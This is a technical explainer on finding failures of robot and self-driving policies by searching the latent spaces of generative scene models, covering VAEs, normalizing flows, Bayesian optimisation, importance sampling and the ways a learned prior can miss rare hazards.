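# Searching the latent spaces of generative scene models for robot and vehicle policy failures

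## What it means to search a generative model for failures

Failure search is a way of testing robots and automated vehicles in simulation. An algorithm uses the result of each simulated drive to choose the next traffic situation, working towards those in which the car crashes, rather than following a fixed list or drawing situations at random. Traditionally, engineers describe the situations by hand, with a few numbers each. Newer methods use a generative model, a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, and search among the situations it can produce.

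The *policy under test* is the robot controller or driving planner whose failures the search is meant to find. A *scenario* is everything in the simulated test that the policy does not control, including the motion of other vehicles, the obstacles, the layout of the road, and the camera images.

Random testing needs many runs because a reasonably good policy seldom fails. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated lunar lander with random sensor noise two billion times, which took 520 days of sampling, and estimated its failure probability at about 5.6 in ten million. If a policy fails with probability $P$, the standard deviation of an estimate of $P$ from $N$ random runs, relative to $P$, is $\sqrt{(1-P)/(NP)}$. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) start from this formula in *Enhanced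 Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. For a policy that fails once in ten thousand runs, reducing this relative standard deviation to ten per cent takes about a million runs. Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, report that one simulated flight of an obstacle-avoiding drone takes four to five minutes, so a million flights would take seven to ten years on a single simulator.

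### The problem as a formula

The notation here follows Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Let $x$ be a scenario and let $f$ be the simulator with the policy running inside it, so that $f(x)$ is the record of everything that happened in the run. From that record the tester computes a single number $m(x)$, the *safety margin*. The policy fails when the margin drops below a threshold $\epsilon$. The task is then

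$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } m(x) < \epsilon, \text{ while } x \text{ stays plausible.}$$

The search varies only $x$, while the policy and the simulator stay fixed. Most methods also treat the policy as a black box that can be run but whose internals cannot be inspected.

In the drone tests of Humeniuk and Khomh, the margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle during the flight, and the threshold is 1.5 metres. For a lane-keeping car, they use the share of the vehicle that stays inside its lane, and the car fails once more than 85% of it lies outside. A margin gives the search more information than a pass or fail result. A drone that clears a wall by 1.6 metres passes, but only narrowly, so a slightly different wall is worth trying. When there are several requirements, the usual practice is to take the smallest of the individual margins, but Corso and colleagues warn that the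 combined number can change abruptly and that a variable measured on a large scale can mask the rest.

The second half of the task, plausibility, needs a probability density $p(x)$ that expresses how likely each scenario is in the world. With it, a tester can ask for more than a single failure. Corso and colleagues separate falsification, which is finding any $x$ that makes the policy fail, from finding the most likely such $x$ and from estimating the total failure probability. Delecki and colleagues want samples from the whole *failure distribution*, that is, from $p(x)$ restricted to the scenarios in which the policy fails:

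$$p^{*}(x) \propto \mathbb{1}[m(x) \le \epsilon]\; p(x).$$

Optimisation methods tend to settle on one failure, typically the most extreme or the most likely, and leave other kinds undiscovered. A common compromise keeps the optimiser but adds a reward for the likelihood $p(x)$, so that the search minimises $m(x) - \lambda\, p(x)$, where the tester sets the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the search can have a truck swerve across three lanes into the car under test. If $\lambda$ is large, the search returns ordinary traffic. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes the central challenge of the field as exposing failures while staying within what could actually occur.

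A plausible scenario can still be an unfair test of the policy. A scenario is *solvable* if some action by the policy would have avoided the failure, but a car boxed in on all sides may be in a realistic position that no driver could escape. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, discard such cases as useless for improving a planner.

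### Two ways to write a scenario down

To test a car following another on a motorway, an engineer might define $x$ with two numbers, the speed of the lead car and the moment at which it brakes. Fifty values of each give 2,500 combinations, few enough to run them all. Each combination is easy for a person to interpret, and the grid includes some that nobody has ever recorded. But these two numbers can't describe a car cutting in from the next lane or a pedestrian, so the search will never find failures that involve them.

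More detailed hand-made descriptions extend the limit but don't remove it. Humeniuk and Khomh describe a drone's obstacle course with 19 numbers, which give the number of boxes (up to three) and each box's position, length, width, height and rotation. They describe the road for the lane-keeping car with a list of 17 curvature values. Every number must stay within an allowed range, boxes can't overlap, and roads can't cross themselves. Numbers like these, which describe the scenario directly, are *raw inputs*.

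A recording of real traffic is at the other extreme. Rempe and colleagues represent a scene as the trajectories of all its vehicles, with a two-dimensional position, a heading, a speed and a rate of turn for each vehicle at each time step. Ten vehicles over twenty steps make a thousand numbers. This format can represent almost any interaction, such as a gap that closes because one driver yielded to another. But it offers no sensible way to vary the scene, because changing a few of the numbers at random makes a car jump sideways. Computing the trajectories from accelerations with a simple physical model of a vehicle prevents the jumps, but the traffic as a whole can still behave unrealistically. Earlier methods therefore tended to pick one or a few adversary vehicles in advance and perturb only those.

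The cars in a replayed recording also don't react to the policy, so if it brakes earlier than the human driver did, they carry on as if nothing had changed. A *closed-loop* test, in which the policy's actions change what happens next, needs some model of how other road users respond. Near-collisions are rare in recorded driving, too.

### Generative models and their latent vectors

A generative model offers something between the two descriptions. It is trained on a finite set of examples, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats as draws from an unknown distribution. Training adjusts a neural network until its own distribution comes close to that one. The trained model's input is the *latent vector*, a list of numbers $z$ that a part of the model called the *decoder* converts into a scenario. A failure search varies $z$, and the decoder produces the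 scenario's raw inputs.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) has the plainest latent vector. It consists of two networks. The encoder $q(z\mid x)$ turns a scenario into a distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder $p(x\mid z)$ turns a latent vector back into a scenario. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

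The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution, and subtracting it keeps the two close. Without it, a latent vector picked at random would usually decode to nonsense. $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, so a VAE gives only an approximate probability for a scenario, though the prior density of $z$ is easy to compute. The designer chooses the length of $z$. VAEs also have a well-known weakness, which Lai and colleagues explain. Where two different examples share a region of latent space, the best decoder under the usual squared-error training outputs their average. This blurs images, and in traffic it could produce a car that steers a path between a left turn and a right turn.

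In a conditional VAE, the prior and the decoder also receive context. The traffic model in STRIVE, the planner-testing system of Rempe and colleagues, takes the map and the past motion of every vehicle as context, and its prior is a separate normal distribution for each vehicle. The latent vector therefore consists of one shorter vector per vehicle, and the decoder turns these jointly into future trajectories. Likelihood depends on the context, so a manoeuvre that is common at one junction can be improbable at another.

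A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random noise, the latent vector, into examples, and trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell those examples from real ones. A GAN defines no explicit density over scenarios, so a search that penalises improbable ones can use only the density of the noise. Humeniuk and Khomh chose a VAE partly because GAN training is unstable and can collapse onto a few kinds of output. GANs are still used in this field, and the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes RouteGAN, which generates driving scenarios for testing planners.

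Normalizing flows are invertible. A flow is a chain of reversible transformations $T$ that carries a simple distribution, again usually a standard normal, onto the data, with $x = T(z)$. The probability of a scenario follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Invertibility fixes the length of $z$: it must have exactly as many entries as $x$. It also means that a known failure has one exact latent vector, which a search can use as a starting point.

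In a diffusion model, a fixed process mixes a little random noise into a training example at each of many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps one at a time. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the result, so it serves as the latent vector, and it has the same size as the output. Many samplers instead add fresh noise at every step, so the latent vector must include all the noise draws and is much longer.

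Flow matching achieves a similar result by training a velocity field that moves points along smooth paths from one distribution to another. The starting point of each path is the latent vector, which need not be noise. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching to transform ordinary scenes into safety-critical ones.

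Diffusion and flow matching do not shorten the description by themselves, so several driving systems combine them with an autoencoder. AdvScene, the system in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), compresses lanes and vehicles with a VAE and then runs a diffusion model on the compressed codes. Either the compressed code or the noise from which the diffusion model generates it can serve as the latent vector, and searches over the two behave differently.

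### One pass through the search

Humeniuk and Khomh's drone experiment illustrates the full search loop. The algorithm draws 40 latent vectors of 19 numbers each from a standard normal distribution. The decoder turns each vector into a 19-number obstacle course, which a fixed rule converts into boxes in the simulator. The drone flies each course, and the simulator scores it by how close the drone came to an obstacle. The algorithm then uses small random tournaments to pick vectors with good scores as parents. It mixes pairs of parents and perturbs some of the results to obtain 20 new latent vectors, which go through the decoder and the simulator in the same way. It keeps the best 40 of the old and new vectors and repeats the cycle until it reaches its limit on time or number of runs. At four to five minutes a flight, flying the first 40 courses one after another takes about three hours.

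Only the last step, the choice of the next latent vectors, differs much between methods:

- Gradient search follows the slope of the margin with respect to $z$, which requires a policy and a simulator that one can differentiate, or a differentiable stand-in for them.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of latent vectors and recombines and mutates the best, as in the drone example.
- Bayesian optimization fits a cheap statistical model (a surrogate) to the margins measured so far and runs the simulator where that model predicts low values or is very uncertain. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists surrogate models among the standard tools for falsification, along with reinforcement learning and tree search.
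- Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution $q$, refits $q$ towards the failures after each round, and weights every sample by $p/q$ so that the average still estimates the true failure probability.
- Guidance works inside a diffusion or flow model's sampler, where an added term pushes every step towards a goal such as a near collision.

Kruse and colleagues use importance sampling but depart from the loop in how they identify failures. They train a normalizing flow on the outcomes of earlier simulated runs, map a set of known or specified failures back into latent space, and find the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all. A new latent vector counts as a failure if it falls inside. This saves simulator calls, but it requires someone to know already where the failures lie.

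AdvScene moves the search into training. After an ordinary first stage, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the diffusion model's parameters, with a reward that the simulator returns for dangerous outcomes. Plain sampling is then supposed to yield critical scenes without a search over $z$.

### What the model adds and what it may leave out

Searching the latent space is attractive because the decoder supplies the realism that raw trajectories lack. Depending on the design, there may also be fewer dimensions to search. Humeniuk and Khomh kept their latent vectors at 19 and 17 numbers, the same as the raw inputs, because shorter vectors can reconstruct the original tests less accurately. Any advantage of their method therefore has to come from how the decoder arranges the space.

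The training data also determine which hazards the model can readily produce. Humeniuk and Khomh trained each of their VAEs on 10,000 synthetic tests that a genetic algorithm had evolved to be difficult, with long detours for the drone and sharp bends for the car. Rempe and colleagues instead trained on recorded traffic that contained no collisions, and found it difficult to make a vehicle hit the planner's car while holding that vehicle closely to the learned prior. This prior is the probability that the trained model gives to scenarios or to the latent vectors behind them. They therefore relaxed the constraint for the vehicles most likely to cause the crash.

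*Learned-prior bias* is the difference between how likely a trained model rates a scenario and how often that scenario occurs in the world. A search that relies on the model inherits this bias, both in the scenarios it proposes and in the ones it never tries. Whether a generative model makes failures easier to find or makes plausible hazards harder to find depends on the shape of its latent space and on its training data. A high count of failures found cannot settle this question, because it doesn't include failures that the decoder could not generate.

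## Why latent coordinates could make failures easier to find

Searching a latent space could make failures easier to find for three reasons. The space may have fewer coordinates than the raw inputs. It may spread probability more evenly, so that simple search distributions fit it better. Its points may also decode to scenarios that obey rules that random raw inputs break. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

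### Fewer coordinates

A grid with ten values per coordinate takes 100 tests in two dimensions and $10^{17}$ in 17 dimensions. The lane-keeping tests of Humeniuk and Khomh describe a road with 17 curvature values, and each simulated drive takes half a minute to a minute. At half a minute per drive, running the full grid in sequence would take about 95 billion years.

Bayesian optimization avoids the grid by predicting the margins of tests that nobody has run. Its surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty at every point. Write $g$ for the decoder, so that the latent vector $z$ has the margin $m(g(z))$. The Gaussian process assumes that the margins at two latent vectors are correlated and that the correlation fades with distance, commonly as

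$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far the result of one test carries. Suppose the tester has run $n$ tests and put their margins, shifted to average zero and rescaled to unit variance, into a vector $\mathbf{m}$. Let $K$ be the matrix of correlations among these tests, and $\mathbf{k}(z)$ the list of their correlations with a new point $z$. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the prediction and its variance are

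$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{m}, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = 1-\mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of past margins. Far from every past test, the correlations approach zero, so the prediction returns to the average and the variance to one.

The search then runs the test that scores highest on an acquisition rule. A common choice is expected improvement,

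$$\mathrm{EI}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \eta-m(g(z)))\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the lowest margin so far and the average runs over the surrogate's uncertainty.

The need for data grows with dimension because points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart. The squared distance between two random draws from a $d$-dimensional standard normal averages $2d$. With a length scale of $\ell=1$, the correlation at that distance is $e^{-d}$, which is 0.14 in two dimensions and about $4\times10^{-8}$ in 17. So one past test shifts the prediction at a typical new point in two dimensions but has practically no effect in 17. A longer length scale reduces this problem and is justified if the margin changes slowly or depends on only a few coordinates, but the tester seldom knows in advance whether either is true.

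Bayesian optimization works well with a modest number of hand-chosen parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports that it located the failure clusters of a motion planner with ten to a hundred times fewer simulations than a full grid. A hundredfold reduction would cut a four-parameter grid from 10,000 runs to 100, but it would cut a grid of $10^{17}$ runs only to $10^{15}$, which is still too many to run.

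A decoder can shrink the problem much further if the training data vary in few ways. In *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020) trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on images of 4,096 black or white pixels. Every image showed a single square, and only its size and position varied. With two coordinates, the researchers could search the latent space on a grid.

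But a latent vector need not be shorter than the raw input, and in much of this field it isn't. A normalizing flow keeps the length of its input, so the flows of Kruse and colleagues turn states of 3, 8 and 12 numbers into latent vectors of the same lengths. Humeniuk and Khomh, who kept full-length vectors in their searches, also tested how far the vectors could be shortened. They encoded and decoded 2,000 held-out tests with VAEs of different latent sizes, and counted a decoded test as faithful if its cosine distance from the original stayed below 0.025. With VAEs trained on random tests, some copies exceeded this limit at 16 or fewer coordinates. VAEs trained on tests evolved to be difficult could shorten the drone's 19 numbers to 16 and the road's 17 to 14. On a grid with ten values per coordinate, the road's reduction cuts the number of points by a factor of a thousand but still leaves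 $10^{14}$. Humeniuk and Khomh suggest that the evolved tests compress better because they vary less.

### A rounder distribution

One of the systems Kruse and colleagues test is a wheeled robot that drives for 40 seconds. After 15 seconds, the simulator may randomly reverse the robot's turn, so the final states form two separate groups. If failures occur in both groups and a tester fits a single, round search distribution $q$ to all of them, its centre falls in the nearly empty region between the groups. Samples from that region, where $p$ is close to zero, have importance weights $p/q$ near zero and add almost nothing to the estimate.

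A normalizing flow removes this unevenness by stretching and squeezing the space. The determinant in its change-of-variables formula measures how much the map $T$ changes volume at each point. A small patch holds the same probability before and after, so if its volume doubles, its density halves. A flow that has learned the robot's two groups stretches the part of the normal distribution that maps to the valley, spreading a small amount of probability over a large region.

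For a general map, the determinant takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Kruse and colleagues use coupling layers, each of which leaves one part of the vector unchanged and applies an invertible function to the rest. This makes the matrix of partial derivatives triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. In a chain of layers, the log-determinants add up.

Because $T$ preserves the probability of every region, a failure region that holds one in ten thousand scenarios also holds one in ten thousand latent draws. Random draws from the standard normal therefore find failures no faster than random scenarios from the distribution that the flow has learned. Any gain has to come from the adaptive part of the search. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws samples, keeps the ones closest to failure (a fixed share), refits the search distribution to them and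 repeats. That distribution is usually a mixture of Gaussians, each with ellipsoidal contours, which suit a space where the probability around any point is nearly the same in all directions. On all three of their systems, Kruse and colleagues found that refitting in latent space gave better coverage, the share of true failures with a generated failure close to them.

A flow makes the density round in latent space, but a compact set of failures can become long and curved there. Kruse and colleagues enclose the failures in an ellipsoid, which errs towards counting safe points as failures, and they leave a theory of how training warps these regions to later work. A smooth invertible map also can't split one cloud of points into two, so a thin bridge of improbable points always remains between separate groups.

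A VAE arranges its latent space less exactly, but one latent coordinate can still control several raw inputs that need to change together. Humeniuk and Khomh varied one latent coordinate at a time and held the others fixed. In the drone model, moving the eighth coordinate from −2.38 to 2.38 changed both the rotation and the width of an obstacle. In the road model, one coordinate turned a left bend into a right bend, which would require coordinated changes to many curvature values in the raw inputs. These are individual examples chosen for display. The latent coordinates also share one scale, whereas the drone's raw inputs mix a count of boxes, positions in metres and an angle from 0 to 90 degrees. Rescaling the raw inputs would also put them on a common scale.

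### Scenarios that obey the rules

Besides the bans on overlapping boxes and self-crossing roads, the drone's obstacles must not block the whole path, and a road must stay on the map and not bend too sharply. Random raw inputs often break these rules. A genetic algorithm can also combine two valid parents into an invalid child, and Humeniuk and Khomh give such a child a low score. A decoder trained only on valid tests should rarely produce invalid ones. Humeniuk and Khomh trace this idea to Bentley and colleagues, who first ran a genetic algorithm to collect solutions that satisfied the constraints and then trained a VAE on them. On a planning problem for delivery robots, Bentley and colleagues' search found valid solutions to every variant and outperformed a standard genetic algorithm.

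However, ordinary VAE training doesn't enforce the rules. The reconstruction term penalises the numerical difference between input and output, and a tiny difference can make two boxes touch. Humeniuk and Khomh show a valid obstacle course and a valid road that the VAE reconstructs with only slight changes, but both reconstructions are invalid. They suggest adding a penalty for broken constraints to the training loss.

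Invalid tests do little damage when the search is over boxes or roads, because a quick check can reject them before the simulator starts. No comparable check exists for whether ten cars move as human drivers would. A tester working with traffic therefore depends far more on the decoder, and it matters more if the search leaves the region where the decoder is reliable.

### Where the decoder has had no training

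The method of fitting a surrogate to latent vectors comes from chemistry, where each test is also expensive. In *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) trained networks to turn a molecule's text formula into a latent vector and back. They fitted a Gaussian process to the vectors of 2,000 molecules and searched for molecules that scored high on a mixture of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Their search beat random search and a genetic algorithm. But a plain autoencoder left large "dead areas" that decoded to strings describing no possible molecule, so they used a VAE, which adds noise to every encoded example so that the decoder also learns to decode nearby points. Even with the VAE, the share of valid strings ranged from 70% to less than 1%, depending on the conditions.

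Noise helps only near the training examples, and the search can be drawn away from them. Expected improvement favours uncertain points, and the surrogate's uncertainty is highest far from all data. Nearly all draws from a $d$-dimensional standard normal prior lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, or 4.1 for 17 coordinates. If a search treats all points in a box from −3 to 3 on each coordinate as equally eligible, a typical point lies about 7.1 from the centre, farther out than all but a few in a hundred thousand draws from the prior. The centre is also untypical, so pulling latent vectors towards it doesn't lead back to the training data. For this reason, Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues interpolated between two molecules along an arc rather than a straight line.

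Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether distance from the training data was the cause. They perturbed the latent vectors of training molecules by about 1%, 10% or 50% and decoded each vector 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the perturbation grew, and it was lowest for vectors that Bayesian optimization had chosen. Far from the data, the decoder tended to produce methane, which is written in this notation as C, by far the most common character in the training set. The equivalent in a traffic model might be a car that drives straight on whatever the others do.

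Their remedy multiplies the acquisition score by an estimate of the probability that a point decodes properly:

$$\mathrm{EIC}(z)=\mathrm{EI}(z)\,\Pr(\mathcal{C}(z)),$$

where $\mathcal{C}(z)$ is the event that $z$ decodes successfully in a large enough share of attempts. They trained a neural network to estimate this probability from about 235,000 latent vectors, half of them good and half bad. Until the search finds a point that meets a minimum confidence, it ignores the objective and looks only for validity. Over 80% of the points chosen this way decoded to usable molecules, against under 5% without the constraint. "Usable" meant a valid string of at least about five characters, and the lead in distinct new molecules was much smaller. The quality scores are better evidence. On the three objectives, the average new molecule ranked at the 92nd, 72nd and 79th percentiles of the training set,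 compared with the 36th, 14th and 11th for the unconstrained search.

Imperfect reconstruction causes a subtler error. To start the surrogate with existing tests, a tester encodes each scenario and attaches its measured margin to the resulting latent vector. If the vector decodes to a slightly different scenario, it carries the wrong margin. A drone course that fails by a few centimetres could decode to one that passes. *Latent Bayesian Optimization via Autoregressive Normalizing Flows* (2025) calls this the value discrepancy problem and replaces the VAE with a normalizing flow, which has an exact inverse. A flow can also be added to a compressed model. For inverse problems in physics, *A unified physics-informed generative operator framework for general inverse problems* (2025) fits a flow that maps the training set's latent vectors to a standard normal, then starts each optimisation from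 a point drawn from that normal. This makes the starting points typical of the training data, although later steps can still drift away from it.

### Retraining the model during the search

Keeping the search close to the training data makes its outputs valid but also prevents it from finding anything very different. Tripp and colleagues call the part of latent space that holds nearly all the prior's probability the feasible region. Training fills this region in rough proportion to the data, so if most examples score badly, most of the region decodes to bad examples. In their toy task, the goal was to find the image with the largest lit area. The largest square in the training images covered 400 of the 4,096 pixels, and even a grid search of the whole latent space found nothing close to a fully lit image. Likewise, if a model is trained on safe traffic, little or none of its feasible region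 may decode to crashes.

They therefore retrain the generative model as the search proceeds, giving high-scoring examples more weight:

$$w(x)\propto\frac{1}{kN+\mathrm{rank}(x)},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, the best has rank 0, and a small $k$ concentrates the weight at the top. With 10,000 examples and $k=0.001$, the best 100 receive about 35% of the total weight. Without weighting they would receive 1%. The algorithm trains the model on the weighted data, runs a batch of 5 or 50 tests chosen by the surrogate (or by the grid, in the toy task), adds the results and retrains. A few good new examples can thus reshape the latent space. On a standard molecule benchmark, the method reached a score of 27.84 with 500 evaluations, compared with 11.84 for the best earlier machine-learning result, which used about 5,000. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato had already criticised that benchmark's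 objective, because chemists want its main ingredient, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, to stay within a range. The record therefore shows that the search can travel far from its data, and is weaker evidence that it arrives at useful molecules. A crash search that retrains towards ever smaller margins carries the same risk of ending in collisions that no one would see on a road.

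After several rounds of retraining weighted towards failures, the model also assigns high probabilities to crashes, so a tester has to use the original model to estimate how likely a scenario is in real traffic.

### Use in robot and vehicle tests

Weighted retraining is hard to carry over to robots mainly because scoring takes so long. Tripp and colleagues need a large set of scored examples before the search begins, and scoring 10,000 drone courses at four to five minutes a flight would occupy one simulator for about a month. Humeniuk and Khomh, who use a genetic algorithm and no surrogate, found a faster way to choose training data. They evolved their training tests towards long detours and sharp bends, which a program can measure without running the simulator. Collecting the data took 4.7 hours for the drone and under an hour for the car. This amounts to a single round of weighting before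 the search, with weak examples thrown away. Their advantage over raw inputs shrank sharply when they trained the VAE on random tests instead, so most of the advantage came from the choice of data.

Other work uses individual parts of the approach. *AutoODD* (2025), a method for finding where black-box models fail, describes earlier work that runs Bayesian optimization in the semantic space of a prompt-controlled traffic simulator to find interactions that a planner handles badly. It also covers a search for harmful prompts over text embeddings (latent vectors of sentences), in which the acquisition rule penalizes candidates that resemble earlier ones. *AutoODD* describes this design as transferable to physical systems, where it would make optimizers less likely to return the same failure repeatedly.

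*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses a latent space to define the target of the search, which takes place in the parameters of a motion predictor. A VAE trained on human crash data encodes the relative state of the automated vehicle and one other road user, and the method divides the resulting space into clusters of risky states. The tester picks a cluster, and the optimiser adjusts the predictor's parameters until the simulated encounter ends in a state that encodes close to it. This avoids decoding from untrained regions and spares the tester from writing a formula for each kind of danger by hand, but the targets are limited to the kinds of risk in the crash records.

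## How a learned prior can exclude or discount a hazard

A search over latent vectors can miss a real hazard in three ways. The decoder may be unable to produce it from any latent vector. The decoder may produce it only from a region of latent space to which the prior gives almost no probability. Or the search may penalise it as unrealistic and return a milder one.

A tester who has a recording of the hazard can tell which of these has happened by looking for the latent vector whose output comes closest to the recording. If even the closest output differs in a way that matters, the decoder excludes the hazard. If the match is good but the vector lies far outside the region that holds most of the prior's probability, the prior discounts the hazard. If the match is good and the vector lies inside that region, the search failed to find the hazard. For hazards that nobody has recorded, the tester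 has to reason from how the model was built and trained.

### How many hazards the training data contain

Suppose a hazard occurs in a fraction $p$ of all scenes, and a data set holds $N$ scenes drawn independently. The probability that the hazard appears in none of them is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a hazard occurs in 1 in 100,000 scenes on average, a data set of 1,200 scenes has a 99% chance of containing no examples of it, and a data set of 100,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. The larger set also has a 37% chance of containing exactly one, so about three times in four the model has at most one example to learn from. A data set needs about 300,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

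These figures optimistically assume that the data are a fair sample of traffic. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) observe in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available driving data often contain only typical behaviour and omit rare events.

A learned prior can cover a hazard that is missing from its training data. Suppose a hazard requires two drivers to brake hard at the same moment, and each does so in one scene out of 316. If the two are independent, the combination occurs in one scene out of 100,000. A data set of 1,200 scenes probably lacks the combination but contains about four examples of each driver braking hard, and a model that learns these parts and combines them freely will give the hazard roughly the right probability. This is the best case for a learned prior, and it depends on the drivers braking independently. If half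 of those hard stops have a shared cause, such as ice on the road, the true frequency of the combination is one in 632, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of about 160.

Even when the data do contain rare events, training makes poor use of them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this problem its name and a short proof. Let $X$ be the contribution of one training example to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. Let $B$ be the set of safety-critical examples, which make up a share $\rho$ of the data, and suppose the contributions of all other examples average out to zero. Averaging $X$ over everything and averaging $X\cdot\mathbb{1}_B$, which ignores the ordinary examples, then have the same expected value $\mu$. Their variances differ. If the typical size of $X$ is the same inside and outside $B$, then

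$$\mathrm{Var}(X\cdot\mathbb{1}_B)=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\ \le\ \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\big)=\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

When $\rho$ is one in a million, ordinary training has at least a million times the variance of training on the critical examples alone. Liu and Feng argue that the assumption about the size of $X$ holds best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. They also note that no general method exists for identifying $B$, which has to include near misses as well as crashes.

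They apply this to models of other road users, where some dangerous behaviours have probabilities around one in a million. An absolute error that looks negligible can then be as large as the probability itself. Underestimating the probability leads to unexpected failures, while overestimating it makes an automated vehicle too cautious.

### Hazards the decoder cannot produce

Both STRIVE and the flow-matching system of Gong and colleagues predict how each vehicle accelerates and turns, and then compute its path with a simple vehicle model. In the simplest form of such a model, a car at position $(x,y)$ with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ moves according to

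$$\dot{x}=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot{y}=v\sin\theta.$$

Its sideways speed is $-\dot{x}\sin\theta+\dot{y}\cos\theta$, which equals zero for every $v$ and $\theta$, and therefore for every latent vector. In a constructed example, a car on ice travels at 10 metres per second while pointing 45 degrees away from its direction of motion, so it slides sideways at about 7 metres per second. No latent vector decodes to this motion, so its probability under the model is exactly zero, and neither a longer search nor a weaker realism penalty can change that. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest using vehicle models with friction so that scenarios can include slipping. The restriction also helps, as Rempe and colleagues note, because it keeps vehicle motion physically plausible even when the latent vector is improbable.

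The starting scene also limits what the search can find. Both systems take the vehicles and their past motion from an existing scene and generate only what those vehicles do next. If the recording has no pedestrian behind a parked van, the search cannot add one who steps out.

A latent vector shorter than the raw input also leaves scenarios out. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) note in passing, in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, that a decoder can match a distribution that fills the whole space of raw inputs only if it has at least as many latent coordinates as raw inputs. Suppose the raw inputs are the accelerations $a_1$ and $a_2$ of a lead car and the car behind it, and these accelerations are always equal in the training data. A model with one latent coordinate learns $a_1=a_2=z$ and reconstructs every example perfectly. No latent vector produces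 the scenario in which the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower doesn't brake. The reconstruction error on ordinary traffic is zero and so gives no warning of this omission.

Normalizing flows, and diffusion models whose noise has as many dimensions as the output, avoid this last limit. In principle, they give every scenario some probability, but how much they give a hazard still matters.

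### Hazards the prior makes negligible

VAEs, GANs and most normalizing flows start from a Gaussian latent vector and pass it through a network. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of that network, its Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the latent vector by a distance $\delta$ moves the output by at most $L\delta$. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Salmona and colleagues prove that, for any set $A$ of outputs and its enlargement $A_r$, which contains everything within distance $r$ of $A$,

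$$\Pr\big(g(Z)\in A_r\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{L}+\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr(g(Z)\in A)\big)\right).$$

If $A$ is a set of ordinary scenarios that holds half of the probability, then $\Phi^{-1}(1/2)=0$, and the chance of generating a scenario farther than $r$ from $A$ is at most $1-\Phi(r/L)$. This Gaussian tail bound holds for any number of latent coordinates or raw inputs.

This can make a large difference. In a constructed example, the true braking strength of a lead car follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and tails that fall off exponentially. A model with the decoder $x=\sigma z$ matches this distribution's mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ exactly.

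| Braking beyond the mean by more than | World (Laplace) | Model (Gaussian) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 7.2 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.7 in 1,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 55 |
| 5 standard deviations | 4.2 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10 million | about 1,500 |

Among 100,000 real scenes, about 42 would pass the 5-standard-deviation mark. The model would generate one in every 3.5 million.

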